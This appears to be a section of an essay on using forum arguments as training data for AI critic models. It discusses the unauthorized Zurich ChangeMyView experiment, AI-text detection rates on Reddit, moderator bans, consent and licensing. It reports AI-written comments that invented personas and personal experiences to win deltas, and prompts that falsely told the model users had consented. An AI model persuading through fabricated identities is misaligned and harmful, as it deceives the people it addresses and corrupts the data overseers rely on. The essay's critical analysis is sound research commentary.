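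*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a prompt in which the team barred the model from lying about facts and real events but allowed it to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". These instructions conflict whenever the model offers an invented past experience as evidence.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a Llama model to label 1,532 of the experiment's comments, which Reddit had let the moderators release. The model labeled 42.9% as claiming an identity in the first person, such as a profession, a nationality or having survived something, 64.7% as appealing to personal experience, and 74.8% as referring to outside sources, such as studies or laws. The researchers checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Some of the outside sources may have been real, but any claim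 by a language model to be a veteran or a nurse is false.

A delta won this way is a corrupt label. Suppose a reply to the rice post says, "I'm a nurse, and I looked after a man who nearly died from reheated rice." The poster can't check this and has no reason to doubt it, so they could reasonably reconsider. The delta then shows that the evidence would have been good if it were true. Checking the conclusion wouldn't catch the problem, because reheated rice can make people ill. A critic trained on the comment would learn that inventing a witness helps to win an argument, and an overseer would be even less able than the poster to discover the invention.

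People lie on forums too, so some of the deltas in older datasets were probably awarded for invented stories. But most people have only a few relevant experiences, while a model can make up a person with the ideal experience for every thread.

Willison points out that the invented personas also undermine the comparison with people. The experiment may show only that debaters who can make up their experiences do better than debaters who mostly stick to the truth. The same problem affects the fine-tuned model's 9%. If that model invented fewer personas than the others, that alone might explain its lower score. The released comments can't be used to check this, because the archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each one.

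### Telling machine-written comments apart

According to the abstract, no ChangeMyView user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because the forum's Rule 3 seems to have normally restricted such accusations, and some readers may have kept quiet. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the rule didn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit also noticed something about the accounts, since the researchers told users that 21 of the 34 had been "shadow-banned" (their comments hidden from everyone else) within two weeks, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

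Anyone mining the forum can remove the known accounts. Comments from unidentified accounts are a harder problem, and estimates of how many there are depend heavily on the detector.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched for machine-written text in 9 million long comments posted from 2022 to 2024 on 51 Reddit forums, including ChangeMyView. Discussion forums had the least. The highest monthly share in that group was 1.28%, on r/politics, compared with 6.33% on r/askscience and 8.46% on r/teenagers. The researchers counted a comment only if their detector gave it at least 99% confidence, and lowering this to 95% doubled the estimate. The detector also produced false positives, flagging some r/teenagers comments from before ChatGPT existed, many of them repetitive or unpunctuated.

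*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a different detector and found that the machine-written share of Reddit rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in October 2024. Much of the first figure is probably false alarms, because ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. The rise of about one point is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. On the question-and-answer site Quora, the share rose from 2.06% to 38.95%, so the choice of site may matter more than the choice of filter.

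The most recent estimate runs to November 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared advice forums with hobby forums, where people have less reason to use a chatbot. Machine-written posts increased by 2 to 3 percentage points more on the advice forums, and comments showed no such difference. This is encouraging because critiques come from comments. But the method measures only the difference between the two groups of forums, so it would miss an increase that affected both equally.

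It would also miss comments that the detectors can't recognise. Ibrahim and Zaki had four models write replies to real posts and tested whether two detectors could tell them from human comments. The detector that La Cava and colleagues also used scored 0.79 for GPT-4o, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.55 and 0.66 for the other three models. The second detector scored 0.94 for GPT-4o but only 0.70 for GLM-5.2, a model from 2026. La Cava and colleagues studied longer comments, which are easier to classify. Even so, estimates for comments may be low partly because detectors miss some machine-written ones, and newer models are likely to be even harder to detect.

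Filtering by votes won't remove these comments either. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of human and machine-written comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. Several of those cases came from r/teenagers, where the detector is least reliable, but the results don't suggest that voters score machine-written text lower.

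Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, count 18 Stack Exchange communities that had banned AI-written answers by April 2023. Moderators enforced the bans by reading answers themselves and using detection software. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) describes a newer detector whose recommendations led Stack Overflow's moderators to remove suspected ChatGPT answers. After the bans, communities outside science and technology received more questions but resolved a smaller share of them on time. People also wrote longer and more personal questions and answers. Communities with bans may therefore be better sources of human critiques, though moderators can remove only the AI-written answers they recognise.

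The main reason to mine forums is that people notice errors that models miss. Machine-written corrections can be good, but a dataset full of models' comments would have the models' blind spots.

The safest approach is to use only text from before ChatGPT's release, as most of the ChangeMyView studies do. But current models have probably been trained on much of that text, some of the answers are out of date, and none of it contains criticism of a modern chatbot's output.

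### Consent

The team contacted ChangeMyView's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April. They wrote that they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI. They also filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication.

According to the university's account, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The committee later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. The university at first argued that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance, but the researchers then decided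 not to publish. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, they also apologised, and the university said the lead researcher had left before the study began.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team.

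404 Media reprints the prompt that the team used to profile posters. In it, the team told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, although they had done neither. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling raised concerns, but she hadn't opened a formal investigation at the time.

One of the moderators told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that they were happy to provide data to researchers, especially those who asked first, but that the Zurich team had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of observing them. The moderators also pointed to OpenAI's offline persuasion test as a more ethical design. By that standard, mining old threads would probably be acceptable for research. But the moderators can't consent on behalf of everyone who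 has posted, and someone who is happy for academics to study their argument may not want a company to train a commercial model on it.

### Access to the data

Permission from a forum's moderators doesn't give anyone the right to train a model on its threads. Reddit licenses its content to AI developers, including OpenAI and, since February 2024, Google. Developers without a licence risk a lawsuit like the one Reddit has brought against Anthropic.

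Copies are still easy to find. Shepherd's Reddit data came from Pushshift, and Ibrahim and Zaki used its successor, a public archive called Arctic Shift. Downloading text from an archive doesn't give anyone the rights that belong to Reddit or to the people who wrote it. A university group measuring trends and a company training a product could download the same files and be in very different legal positions.

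Stack Exchange is more open in principle. Its users publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse, even commercially, as long as the reuser credits the author and shares any adaptation on the same terms. A published dataset of comment and edit pairs can meet those conditions by linking to each post. It's much less clear how the developer of a critic model trained on thousands of posts would credit their writers, or whether the model would count as an adaptation.

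Ibrahim and Zaki's precautions offer a partial model for protecting the privacy of people in the threads. They did not request usernames, and they dropped deleted posts and discarded the text after scoring it. They also did not follow individual accounts, because their sample included forums for grief and abuse survivors. A team training a critic has to keep the text, but it rarely needs to know who wrote it. It could leave out usernames, sensitive forums, and posts that users have since deleted. This would lose some good corrections, including any that users deleted because they were embarrassed to have been in the argument.
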